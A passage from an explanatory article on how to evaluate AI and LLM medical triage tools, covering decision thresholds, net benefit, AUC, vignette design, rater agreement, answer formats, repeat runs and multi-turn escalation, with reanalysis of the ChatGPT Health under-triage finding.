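where prevalence is the share of users who have an emergency, and w is the odds at the threshold, which equals O/U. The first term counts the emergencies caught. The second counts the needless referrals and converts them into the same unit, much as a trader converts costs in euros into dollars before working out a profit. For the 10,000 users, the net benefit in emergencies caught is:

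| How many times worse a miss is | System A | System B | Refer everyone | Refer nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 71 | 106 | −889 | 0 |
| 24.5 | 140 | 140 | −200 | 0 |
| 50 | 160 | 150 | 4 | 0 |

The last two columns matter because a system is not worth having if it does worse than sending everybody to hospital or sending nobody. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to find the threshold at which a model looks best. The evaluator should first decide which thresholds are clinically reasonable, and only then see how the model performs across them.

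The figure of 24.5 also depends on how common emergencies are among the system's users. In an emergency department where 1,000 of 10,000 patients are emergencies, switching from A to B would avoid only 4.5 needless escalations for each additional missed emergency. On a general health website where 20 of 10,000 users have an emergency, it would avoid about 250. A contract that requires 90% sensitivity everywhere does not allow for this difference. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) say that such a minimum, though it seems reasonable at first, has no basis in decision theory, because reaching it could require very different thresholds in different places.

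### Why a good AUC does not settle the matter

Studies of triage models often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen emergency higher than a randomly chosen non-emergency. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every emergency above every non-emergency has an AUC of 1.

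The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged. The man's 8% would become 0.08%, and a system with a 2% threshold would send him home, along with every other patient. They conclude that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated the risk in men with a raised blood marker, and so did worse than giving all of them a biopsy.

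LLMs can also rank patients well and still make poor decisions. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused written cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. They asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a triage recommendation. The models' probabilities ranked the 576 cases well, 64 of which were clear emergencies, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99. But in the earlier test, ChatGPT Health had caught only about 48% of the emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. The stronger models in the new study caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

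Yamin and colleagues attribute much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage to the weight it gave to avoiding needless referrals, a weight nobody had specified. When they told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies than ChatGPT Health had, with no more needless referrals. This only partly supports their explanation, because lowering a referral threshold normally adds some false alarms. Catching more emergencies without adding any suggests that the service was also applying its threshold inconsistently. They raise this possibility too, but could not check it because that version of the service is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its instructions.

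In the experiment, the models' implied ratios varied widely when they had no instructions, even between settings of the same model. When told which ratio to use, GPT-5.4 followed it closely, the Claude models shifted towards it but not far enough, and some smaller models barely moved unless they were allowed to reason first. A buyer who writes "a missed emergency is 50 times as bad" into a chatbot's instructions therefore still has to check its decisions. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so a threshold taken straight from the formula could be wrong. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose its ratio, have clinicians review a modest sample of local cases, and use the threshold that does the least harm on that sample.

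The most recent summary of models used inside hospitals is *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026), a review published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in October. It covers 27 studies of digital triage, but only four were similar enough to combine. All four tested models that predict critical illness or deterioration among adults in emergency departments. The models' pooled AUC was 0.874, with a likely range of 0.803 to 0.922 for a model in a new setting. Conventional triage scored between 0.740 and 0.797 in the same studies, so the models ranked patients better. However, the four studies date from 2018 to 2021 and do not cover current chatbots.

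Ashour and colleagues also estimated that, at particular thresholds, AI triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 emergency visits. They modelled these figures from the sensitivity and specificity in individual studies rather than counting patients. Where a study did not give the proportion of patients who were critically ill, they typically assumed 5% to 10%.

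Even the least favourable combination, 120 extra escalations for 12 avoided misses, means ten extra escalations for each avoided miss. That would be worthwhile if missing a critical illness is 50 times as bad as a false escalation. But the underlying evidence is weak. Of the 14 prediction-model studies in the review, six had a high risk of bias, seven an unclear risk and one a low risk. Many also failed to report calibration properly, so a buyer cannot tell whether the same threshold would produce similar results in another hospital.

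### What a needless referral costs

O matters even when a wasted afternoon in hospital seems minor compared with a missed heart attack, because 980 wasted afternoons also affect people other than the patients referred.

The most obvious effect of needless referrals is crowding, although they are only one cause of it. *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding*, a systematic review, identifies boarding as one of the most significant causes. Boarding means that admitted patients stay in the emergency department because no ward bed is free. A hospital with full wards could therefore have a crowded emergency department even if its triage software never made a mistake. An operator that cites crowding to justify a high threshold for referral should show how many of the arrivals its system sent.

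A needless referral also burdens the patient with worry, lost time and wages, and sometimes a large bill. If an emergency visit would cost an uninsured woman a month's pay, O is higher for her than for an insured neighbour, and so is her threshold for referral. A system that used these thresholds would miss more emergencies among poor people in order to save them money. It would be better to give both women the same assessment of urgency, tell them what a visit is likely to cost, and let them weigh the cost themselves.

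Needless referrals may also make people less willing to follow advice. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, and warned that over-triage may erode users' trust. If it does, a cautious system can lose some of its benefit. System A tells 180 of the 200 people with emergencies to go to hospital. If 15% of them ignored the advice because of past false alarms, 153 would go, which is fewer than the 160 who would go if everyone followed system B's advice. The 15% is invented, and some people would ignore B as well, but an operator could measure the real figures by asking users a week later what they did.

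### When one patient's priority delays another

The formula assumes that the hospital can see everyone the system refers. Suppose it can see only 650 of the 10,000 users today. System B refers exactly 650 people, including 160 emergencies, and the hospital sees them all. System A refers 1,160 people, including 180 emergencies. If the hospital picks 650 of them at random, it will see only about 101 of the emergencies. A then leaves about 99 emergencies unseen, compared with 40 for B, even though A has the higher sensitivity.

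A's advantage returns if a nurse at the door can pick out the sickest patients. When capacity is fixed, filling places from the highest-ranked patient down works best, so the quality of the ranking matters more and the threshold matters less. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives a way to calculate how much of a model's net benefit remains under such a limit. In its example of an intensive care unit with only three free beds, the limit reduced the benefit of a hypothetical admission model. Converting surgical beds for the highest-risk patients restored some of that benefit but made each false positive more harmful.

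Moving one patient up a queue always makes someone else wait longer. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, modelled software that moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's reading list. In their model, false alarms get the same priority as real emergencies, while an emergency that the software misses waits behind every scan it flagged. The software saved the most time for ill patients when the department was busy and short of staff. A missed patient is also likely to be delayed the most in those conditions, because more people will go ahead of them.

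A missed patient can end up worse off than if there had been no triage. Johansson, Fodor and colleagues (2026), in *Triage effectiveness*, propose a scale for measuring this, developed with records of 463,209 visits to eight Swedish emergency departments. A score of 0% means that urgent patients did no better than under first come, first served, and 100% means perfect prioritisation. An urgent patient who joins the queue in tenth place and sees a doctor fifteenth scores −50%. In all eight departments, doctors saw patients in a substantially different order from the one triage had set. Evaluators should therefore calculate the score from when patients saw a doctor, as well as from their triage levels.

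Clinicians also adjust to scarcity. *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* compared intensive care units that usually had free beds with units that were often full. The units with free beds admitted 80.1% of the patients proposed to them, and the fuller units admitted 61.6%. Much of this gap may reflect the lack of beds. But doctors in the fuller units also judged more patients too sick to benefit (9% against 6.3%). Their patients may have been sicker, or the shortage may have influenced the doctors' judgement.

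A hospital has a legitimate reason to raise its threshold when it is busy, because each needless referral then delays more people, which makes O higher. It should change only the threshold, not the risk that the system records for each patient.

### Who should choose the ratio

Statistics can show that system B avoids 24.5 needless referrals for each extra emergency it misses, but not whether that trade-off is acceptable. Experts disagree widely about such trade-offs. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that helps doctors decide how extensively to operate on women with ovarian tumours. Clinicians from several countries suggested risk thresholds for it from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as unnecessary major surgery, whereas a 40% threshold implies that it is only 1.5 times as bad.

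Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight could reasonably want different ones. For a chatbot that only gives advice, there is a good case for letting users choose how cautious it should be, within safe limits. A shared queue needs a common ratio, because otherwise everyone could ask for maximum caution and nobody would gain priority.

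The operator should not set that rule alone, because it may suffer the consequences of only one of the two errors. Patients can say how a needless trip affects them, emergency staff know what another arrival does to the queue, and the payer knows what else the money could buy. They don't have to agree on an exact number. If they all judge a missed emergency to be as bad as 30 to 100 needless referrals, system A is the better choice across that range. If their answers run from 10 to 100, the choice between A and B depends on whose view prevails, and the operator should publish the ratio it adopts, with its reasons, before anyone tests the system.

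## Testing accuracy on written cases

The cheapest way to test a triage system is to give it vignettes, which are written patient cases with known answers. A wrong reply harms nobody, and the tester can include as many rare emergencies as the budget allows. The tester chooses the cases, settles the right answer to each, decides what form the system's answer must take, runs every case several times, and counts the errors by direction and severity.

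### Early audits of symptom checkers

Semigran and colleagues carried out the first systematic audit of symptom checkers in 2015. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, a framework for reporting such tests, they took 45 cases from textbooks and similar sources. A third needed emergency care, a third primary care and a third self-care. Two physicians rated each case separately and then discussed their disagreements, and a researcher who had no part in the rating typed the cases into the symptom checkers. The 23 checkers gave the correct diagnosis in 34% of 770 evaluations, according to the systematic review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*.

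Most later studies copied this procedure. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding and colleagues, 2022) reused the same 45 cases five years later. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* (Fraser, Cohan and colleagues, 2022) compares the two audits. The median checker chose the right level of care in 59.1% of cases in 2015 and 55.8% in 2020. The checkers also missed over 40% of the emergencies in 2020. Picking one of the three levels at random would be correct about 33% of the time.

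Reusing cases lets a tester compare results from different years, but developers can also tune their products to published cases. When Schmieding and colleagues tested symptom checkers, some checkers asked for details that the short cases lacked, such as how long the main symptom had lasted. Two physicians on the team added the details they expected the checkers to need and kept the original answers. An LLM will usually reply without the missing detail, so the tester may never notice that it mattered.

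### The four emergencies behind the 52% figure

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, which researchers at the New York hospital group published in February 2026. The team wrote 60 cases across 21 specialties, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the urgency of each. The possible answers were to stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The team ran each case in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether somebody played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced a barrier such as having no insurance.

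ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies. The release also reports that the tool's suicide-crisis alerts appeared inconsistently. OpenAI replied that the tool is meant to be used in a conversation with follow-up questions, according to DHInsights, a digital health publication. The researchers answered that their standardised, clearly written cases should have made the task easier. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from a centre for diagnostic research in San Francisco, Ranji asked whether the model had learned enough about uncommon but dangerous conditions.

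The released data cannot support such a broad reading. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues found in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that only four of the 60 cases had "emergency department now" as their sole correct answer. Those four cases describe two patients, each written once with vital signs or test results and once without. One patient is having an asthma attack, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when someone with diabetes lacks insulin. Each case had 16 variants, which gave 64 responses in total. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of them, which is where the 51.6% figure comes from, and 28 of those 33 were for the asthma patient.

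According to the release, ChatGPT Health did well on strokes and severe allergic reactions. Neither condition is among the four cases, so these results could not lower the percentage.

Nor are 64 responses to four cases the same as 64 emergencies. Weighing four people 16 times each gives four very reliable weights but a poor estimate of what people weigh. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

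effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of responses, m the number per case, and ρ the share of the variation in the answers that lies between cases, not within them. If all 16 variants of a case always got the same answer, ρ would be 1 and the 64 responses would be worth four. Here ChatGPT Health missed 28 of 32 in asthma and 5 of 32 in ketoacidosis, which puts ρ at about 0.6, so the 64 responses are worth six or seven separate emergencies. The 95% margin around 51.6%, which would run from 39% to 64% for 64 independent cases, then stretches from roughly 13% to 90%. Even that assumes somebody drew the cases at random from all emergencies, and nobody did.

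The variants can still show whether a relative's reassurance changes the advice, but they don't add new emergencies to the test. The same caution applies to the comparison in which models given better instructions caught about 50% more emergencies than ChatGPT Health, because that comparison used the same 64 prompts.

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a reference tool for physicians. It under-triaged emergencies in eight of 64 responses (12.5%), all of them to cases without objective data. The other product did so in 33, a large difference, but both results come from the same two patients and reveal little about how either product would handle a stroke or a ruptured appendix.

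### Choosing enough cases, and the right mix

Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) cover a better spread of emergencies in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. They wrote 50 cases across ten kinds of urological emergency, and 25 of the cases needed the emergency department at once. Each kind also had milder cases, so a model could not succeed by reacting to a keyword. In some cases, the patient played down their symptoms or had been misled by a relative. Six models each triaged every case three times, and four of them identified all 25 emergencies every time.

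A system can catch all 25 emergencies in a test and still have a high miss rate. If its true miss rate is p, it will catch 25 independent emergencies in a row with probability (1 − p)^25. A system that misses one emergency in ten would therefore get a perfect score about one time in 14. With 95% confidence, a perfect score rules out only miss rates above about 11%. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, a tester needs about 300 different emergencies without a miss.

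The mix of cases also affects the overall score. The six models averaged 89.1% accuracy, but Cai and colleagues point out that a rule sending everybody to the emergency department would have scored 50% and missed nobody who needed care. A buyer should therefore recalculate accuracy for the local mix of patients. The models were weaker on mild cases. Depending on the model, they recognised between 51.5% and 87.9% of the cases in which the patient could safely stay at home.

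Past failures are a good source of difficult cases. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on the cases of real patients whose incorrect triage had been reported to the authorities, and the checker reached 91% accuracy. Such cases show whether software repeats known human mistakes. They are less likely to expose mistakes that only software makes, so a tester also needs ordinary cases, including some in which the patient mentions the important symptom last.

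### Who decides the right answer

Physicians disagree about the correct answer to the asthma case. The patient has taken four doses from an inhaler and can still speak in full sentences. Mount Sinai's three physicians judged that he should go to the emergency department immediately. A physician on the replication team, with experience in emergency departments and telephone triage, judged it appropriate and safe to advise him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. One reviewer's judgment is not enough to overturn that of a panel that worked from guidelines, but most of the 51.6% depends on which of them is right.

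Fraile Navarro and colleagues also object that the Mount Sinai team created the versions without data by deleting the measurements and keeping the same answer. Somebody with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading, so a realistic ketoacidosis case without one would involve someone who does not yet know they have diabetes, and the answer to that case might be different.

Disagreement of this kind is common. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 50 clinicians rated 112 psychiatric cases on a four-level scale, with five to eight ratings for each case. Any two clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63.1% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, which researchers remove with a statistic called kappa:

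κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance would have produced about 26% agreement, so kappa is 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The clinicians disagreed most over the two middle levels. The chatbots did worst on the milder of these, assessment within a week, which they got right only 19.6% of the time. A chatbot that scores 65% against one clinician's answers across all 112 cases is doing about as well as another clinician would, but an evaluator can only know this if some clinicians take the test too.

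The psychiatric researchers sorted the cases by how closely the clinicians' ratings agreed. In 62 cases, at least 75% of the ratings matched, and that level became the only correct answer. In another 48, the ratings fell between two neighbouring levels, and either counted as correct. The researchers excluded two cases because the ratings were too scattered. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies when judged against the level for which the researchers had written each case, but 8.1% when judged against the clinicians' consensus.

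Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, followed a stricter procedure for questions about lungs and breathing. A panel of five clinicians wrote a marking guide for each question, allowing a range of answers where more than one was reasonable, and locked the guides before any chatbot had replied. They dropped ten candidate questions because they could not settle on a stable answer. Dropping such questions avoids marking chatbots against unsettled answers, but it also removes some of the cases that are hardest in practice, so a test report should give the number dropped.

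Hospital records provide real cases that staff have already triaged. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) used all 16,107 adult walk-in visits to a German university emergency department over five months. They compared the models' ESI levels with the nurses', using a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The results ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only prompts that led the model through the decision step by step produced results near the top of that range, and these prompts made more difference than the model's size or design. No model scored above 0.30 on whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or the urgent care practice next to it.

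A Greek study, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, compared the triage levels assigned by seven models with those that 25 emergency physicians had given 39,375 patients. The best model had a kappa of about 0.47 and matched the physicians' level exactly in 61.7% of cases.

Agreement with staff is a good measure of a model's accuracy only if the staff's decisions were correct. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* warns that the triage levels nurses record on arrival are prone to mistakes, and prefers a Korean dataset whose levels a group of experts reviewed afterwards. When a nurse's level is wrong and the model's is right, the model is marked wrong. An evaluator can check for this by drawing a hundred disagreements at random and asking clinicians to choose between the two levels without knowing which came from the model. Hospital records also contain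 a nurse's notes and measurements, so they are much better suited to testing software that assists the nurse than a chatbot that people consult at home.

### Letters and free text

The Mount Sinai researchers asked ChatGPT Health for exam-style answers. It had to use only the information in the message, state its confidence and choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

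Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected that these instructions affected the score, and they tested this twice. In the first study, they wrote 17 cases and gave them to five models publicly available through a developer interface. (ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work.) The models scored 63.6% under exam conditions and 70.1% when allowed to answer a patient-style message freely.

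They then changed only the form of the answer in their asthma case and ran each version 25 times per model. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it in every run. Two Claude models recommended it in every run in both formats. In a smaller test, the ban on questions, the word limit and the instruction to use only the message had much less effect than requiring a letter.

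The team had concluded from the first study alone that natural conversation restores the models' accuracy, but withdrew that conclusion because of the second study. This time they tested six models on the basic versions of Mount Sinai's own 60 cases. An LLM rewrote each case in a patient's words. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency. Two LLM judges converted the free-text replies into the four levels.

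| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full exam instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text now did slightly worse than the exact exam prompt, at 78.7% against 81.8%. The difference was much larger on the four emergencies, and the 50% figure there happens to be close to the original headline figure.

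Much of that 50% comes from the four-level scale, which has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". In free text, the models typically told the ketoacidosis patient without test results to check glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they often put "today" in the slower category. All 48 judgements that counted as under-triage were of this kind. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. Xiao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving same-day care its own level.

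In about 60% of the free-text replies, the advice depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported. A test that ends after one reply has to score this conditional advice as if it were a final decision.

Because the models wrote new replies for each format, the experiment cannot show whether their recommendations changed or the judges scored similar advice differently. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* by examining the internal activity of three small open models. While a model was processing the patient's story, a simple classifier could tell from this activity whether the case was an emergency, almost equally well in either format. The signal was weaker when the model chose its letter. This suggests that the format affects the model mainly when it chooses its answer. Answering by letter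 did not always reduce accuracy. Free text raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points in the smallest model but lowered it by 10 in a larger one from the same family.

In the psychiatric study, the answer format made little difference. The chatbots caught 94.4% of emergencies when they had to pick a triage level and 96.2% when they wrote one sentence of advice. The researchers had asked for that sentence to include the timing of any assessment, which probably left less to interpret. Testers can ask for timing too, but they should also run the product exactly as patients will use it. If the two versions give different results, someone has to read the replies.

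LLM judges are good enough for some of this reading. In the same study, two human coders agreed with each other on 82.6% of the replies and with the LLM judge on 81.6%. LLM judges did much worse at rating the overall quality of replies. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2's ratings of triage replies for qualities such as relevance and completeness correlated with clinicians' ratings at only about 0.19, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

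### What remains of the ChatGPT Health finding

ChatGPT Health handled the asthma patient less cautiously than other models, and the answer format does not fully explain the difference. When given the basic version of the case with measurements and the same exam instructions, six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health chose the 24-to-48-hour option. Mount Sinai reports that in one asthma scenario, ChatGPT Health mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. If the three physicians were right about the urgency, its advice to wait was a serious fault.

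The replication's second study used only the basic version of each case, in which nobody plays down the symptoms. In a side test on the original prompts for the ketoacidosis case without test results, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency department in all eight variants where nobody played down the symptoms, but in only one of the eight where someone did. GPT-5.2 was right in all 16. The Mount Sinai team therefore had good reason to test reassurance from friends and relatives, and an evaluator who skips it may miss dangerous errors.

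The 52% is not a sound estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and it is even less sound as an estimate for consumer chatbots in general. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergency cases in their basic versions. It was right on 80.0% of the basic versions of all 60 cases, close to the 81.8% average for the six other models. Neither team let a model ask the patient a question and then use the reply, so neither team's results show how often the product fails in ordinary use.

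### Running each case more than once

An LLM can give different advice when it receives the same message again. Benning and colleagues found substantial variation in 23% of cases. In the urology study, models gave the same triage advice all three times in 78% to 96% of cases.

An average error rate doesn't show how many emergencies sometimes get a wrong answer, which matters because a patient normally gets only one reply. In that study, Claude Opus 4.8 missed the emergency in 5 of 75 responses (6.7%). Those five misses involved three of the 25 emergencies, so for 12% of the emergencies, at least one of the three runs gave advice that could have delayed care. Cai and colleagues report this worst-case rate alongside the average, and other testers should too.

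Running a case three times reliably catches only the more frequent failures. If a system misses a particular emergency one time in ten, three runs have a 27% chance of revealing it, and 20 runs have an 88% chance. A sensible compromise is to run every case a few times and the most dangerous ones 20 times or more.

A triage tool can give consistent answers and still under-triage many patients. Heerschap and colleagues compared an LLM that worked from a prompt alone with a version with added triage rules, and ran 40 cases 20 times through each. The version with rules gave each case the same ESI level every time, while the prompt-only version gave its most common answer 85% of the time. But on 10,030 hospital records, the version with rules under-triaged 29.8% of patients, compared with 13.1% for the prompt-only version.

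Testers should also record the date and everything they can find out about the version. Xiao and colleagues, who used the chatbots' ordinary websites, could confirm only the model name on the screen. They could not tell whether a company had changed the model or its instructions in the few days between their first and second rounds.

### Counting errors by direction and severity

Separate totals for under-triage and over-triage can still conceal the worst errors. The plain system under-triaged 13.1% of patients overall, but 67.1% of those the hospital had placed at ESI level 1. Nearly all of these under-triaged level 1 patients went to level 2. The version with rules under-triaged 85.1% of the level 1 patients and put 45.1% at level 3 or lower, among people who can usually wait. A report should therefore print the full grid, with the correct levels down the side, the system's levels across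 the top and the number of patients in each cell.

Heerschap and colleagues also report an "acceptable" accuracy, which counts a rating one level too urgent as correct. This raises the plain system's score from 57.5% to 86.1%. The measure may suit a hospital with spare capacity, but it hides most over-triage.

Refusals need to be counted separately. OpenEvidence declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 responses, always for milder cases without data. A refusal may be reasonable if it tells the patient what information is missing, but it is a failure if it leaves a worried person with no guidance. A reply can also name the right destination and still do harm, for example by suggesting an unsafe home remedy. Physicians in the urology study rated 28 of 900 replies as dangerous, either for the triage advice or for something else in the text.

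The respiratory study by Xiao and colleagues, published in November 2026, does most of this well. They put 150 questions to three chatbots in July, with 50 questions each at low, moderate and high risk. The chatbots answered in free text, and two respiratory physicians marked the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. Where a reply contained conditions, they scored the advice that fitted the symptoms in the question. These are the results for the 50 high-risk questions, all of which called for emergency care at once:

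| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or acceptable level | 42 (84%) | 36 (72%) | 31 (62%) |
| Under-triage | 4 (8%) | 8 (16%) | 11 (22%) |
| Severe under-triage, included above | 1 (2%) | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) |

These results are better evidence that consumer chatbots miss emergencies than the 52% figure, because they cover 50 separate questions, the test did not force the chatbots to answer with a letter, and specialists marked the answers. The sample is still small. The uncertainty range is about 3% to 19% for ChatGPT's 8%, and about 13% to 35% for Grok's 22%. Over-triage was rare for all three chatbots, at between 5% and 7% of all 150 questions, so Grok's extra misses did not come with fewer needless referrals.

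The table also leaves some replies to the 50 emergency cases unaccounted for. ChatGPT gave 42 acceptable replies and under-triaged 4 cases, which leaves 4 unexplained. Gemini has 6 unexplained replies and Grok has 8. A chatbot cannot over-triage someone who already needs the highest level of care, so these should be replies that gave no clear recommendation. But the paper reports only 2, 3 and 6 of those for the three chatbots across all 150 questions. At least two or three replies per chatbot are therefore in the wrong category, and the true number of missed emergencies could be slightly higher than reported.

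Readers can resolve a discrepancy like this only if they can see the replies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could trace the 52% to two patients because the Mount Sinai team had released its prompts and results. A buyer who pays for a test should likewise ask for every case, reply and mark, with the date of each run.

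## Testing when the system asks, escalates or hands over to a person

A written test usually gives the system the whole case at once and scores one reply. Real patients mention things in whatever order they occur to them. A triage system therefore also has to notice when its advice should change, and then get the patient to somebody who can help. This can take up to six steps, shown here for the man with the tight chest:

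| Step | How it can fail | What a tester would see |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a danger sign | He mentions pain in his left arm and the system carries on as before | The advice stays the same after the tester adds the sign |
| Ask for missing facts | The system advises him without asking whether he is short of breath | No question about a fact that would change the disposition |
| State one clear action | The reply suggests resting, seeing a doctor and perhaps calling an ambulance | Different readers of the same reply name different next steps |
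| Give safety-netting (which changes should make him seek help, and how fast) | The reply only mentions getting help "if it gets worse" | Readers cannot name the changes or the time limit |
| Pass the case to a person | The system promises a call from a nurse but creates no task for one | Nothing in the staff queue, or an entry that omits the arm pain |
| Confirm that someone received it | The task sits in the inbox of a closed clinic | No record of who opened it, or when |

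Some cases need fewer than six steps. An obvious emergency needs no more questions, and a chatbot that only advises may have nobody to pass the case to. But when a patient needs all six, every step has to work. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all six work about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Testers need a separate result for each step, and also need to follow some cases from the first message to the end.

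### Noticing a danger sign

A system can recognise danger and still give the wrong advice, as ChatGPT Health did in the Mount Sinai asthma case. Heerschap and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in a small part of SAFE-Triage, their framework for evaluating triage tools. They ran four heart attack cases 20 times each through their prompt-only tool and a version with added rules. The prompt-only tool named a heart attack as the main diagnosis in 58 of 80 replies, and the tool with rules did so in 40. But the prompt-only tool's most frequent urgency level was correct in only two of the four cases, compared with three for the tool with rules. Four cases are too few to show which tool is safer, but a test that counted only diagnoses would have favoured the prompt-only tool without measuring how often it escalated.

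A tester can check escalation by adding a danger sign partway through a conversation and counting how many more messages the patient has to send before urgent advice appears. The patient should then play the symptom down ("it's probably indigestion") to check that the advice stays urgent.

### Asking before advising

CARE-BENCH is the test in which Hua and colleagues sort replies into four actions. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to help rewrite real consultations and patients' questions as 500 cases. Each case has one to three messages, and the right action can change with each message. In one case, the patient first describes stomach and back pain, then adds that a clinic found blood in their urine and that they nearly faint when they stand up. The right advice at that point is same-day care.

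Eleven models replied to 269 of these stages, which the researchers had kept separate from their development cases. Each model answered once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 then coded every reply as one of the four actions.

The main score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to all four actions. For each action, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that were right. Recall is the share of the stages needing that action in which the model chose it. F1 combines the two:

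F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose asking for information is the right action in 74 stages, and a model asks in 20 stages, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 75% but its recall is 20%, which gives an F1 of 32%. Macro-F1 is the average of the four F1 scores. A model that always recommended a non-urgent appointment would be right in 35% of stages, but its macro-F1 would be 13%.

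Given only the patient's words, the 11 models scored between 31.2% and 50.4%. The added instruction improved ten of them and raised the range to 46.9%–63.4%.

The models did worst when they needed more information before advising. Asking for it was the main action in only 33.5% of replies with the instruction, up from 19.0% without it. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment, which happened in 338 of 814 replies. A patient who accepts that advice may close the chat before mentioning the fact that would have shown the case was an emergency.

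Asking for more information can also be a mistake. It was the models' most frequent error in urgent stages when they weren't given the instruction. With the instruction, they recommended urgent care in 75.8% of those stages, and their most frequent error was recommending a non-urgent appointment.

Macro-F1 doesn't show the direction of a model's errors. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro had similar macro-F1 scores (50.3% and 46.9%), but GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of urgent stages, compared with 37.3% for Gemini Pro. When the right reply was a question or self-care, GPT-5.5 sent the patient to a professional 56.9% of the time, and Gemini Pro did so 14.6% of the time.

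The staged design greatly affects the results. On the cases Hua and colleagues published for testing, models given the instruction chose the right action in 73.9% of final stages, when the patient had revealed everything, but they got every stage of a case right only 34.9% of the time. A conventional vignette test would have produced a figure of about 73.9%.

The 33.5% figure may make the chatbots look slightly worse than they were. Because GPT-5.5 assigned one action to each reply, some of the replies it coded as premature advice may also have contained a question. Two human reviewers checked a sample of its coding and agreed with 95% and 85% of it. A length limit of roughly 225 words may also have cut off the end of about 4% of the replies given with the instruction, and chatbots often put their questions at the end. On the other hand, the simulated patients always revealed the missing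 facts at the next stage, whatever the model had written, while real patients may not volunteer them.

A buyer can run a smaller version of this test on any product. The buyer removes the fact that determines a vignette's urgency and checks whether the system asks for it, then supplies the fact and checks whether the advice changes.

### One action and a safety net

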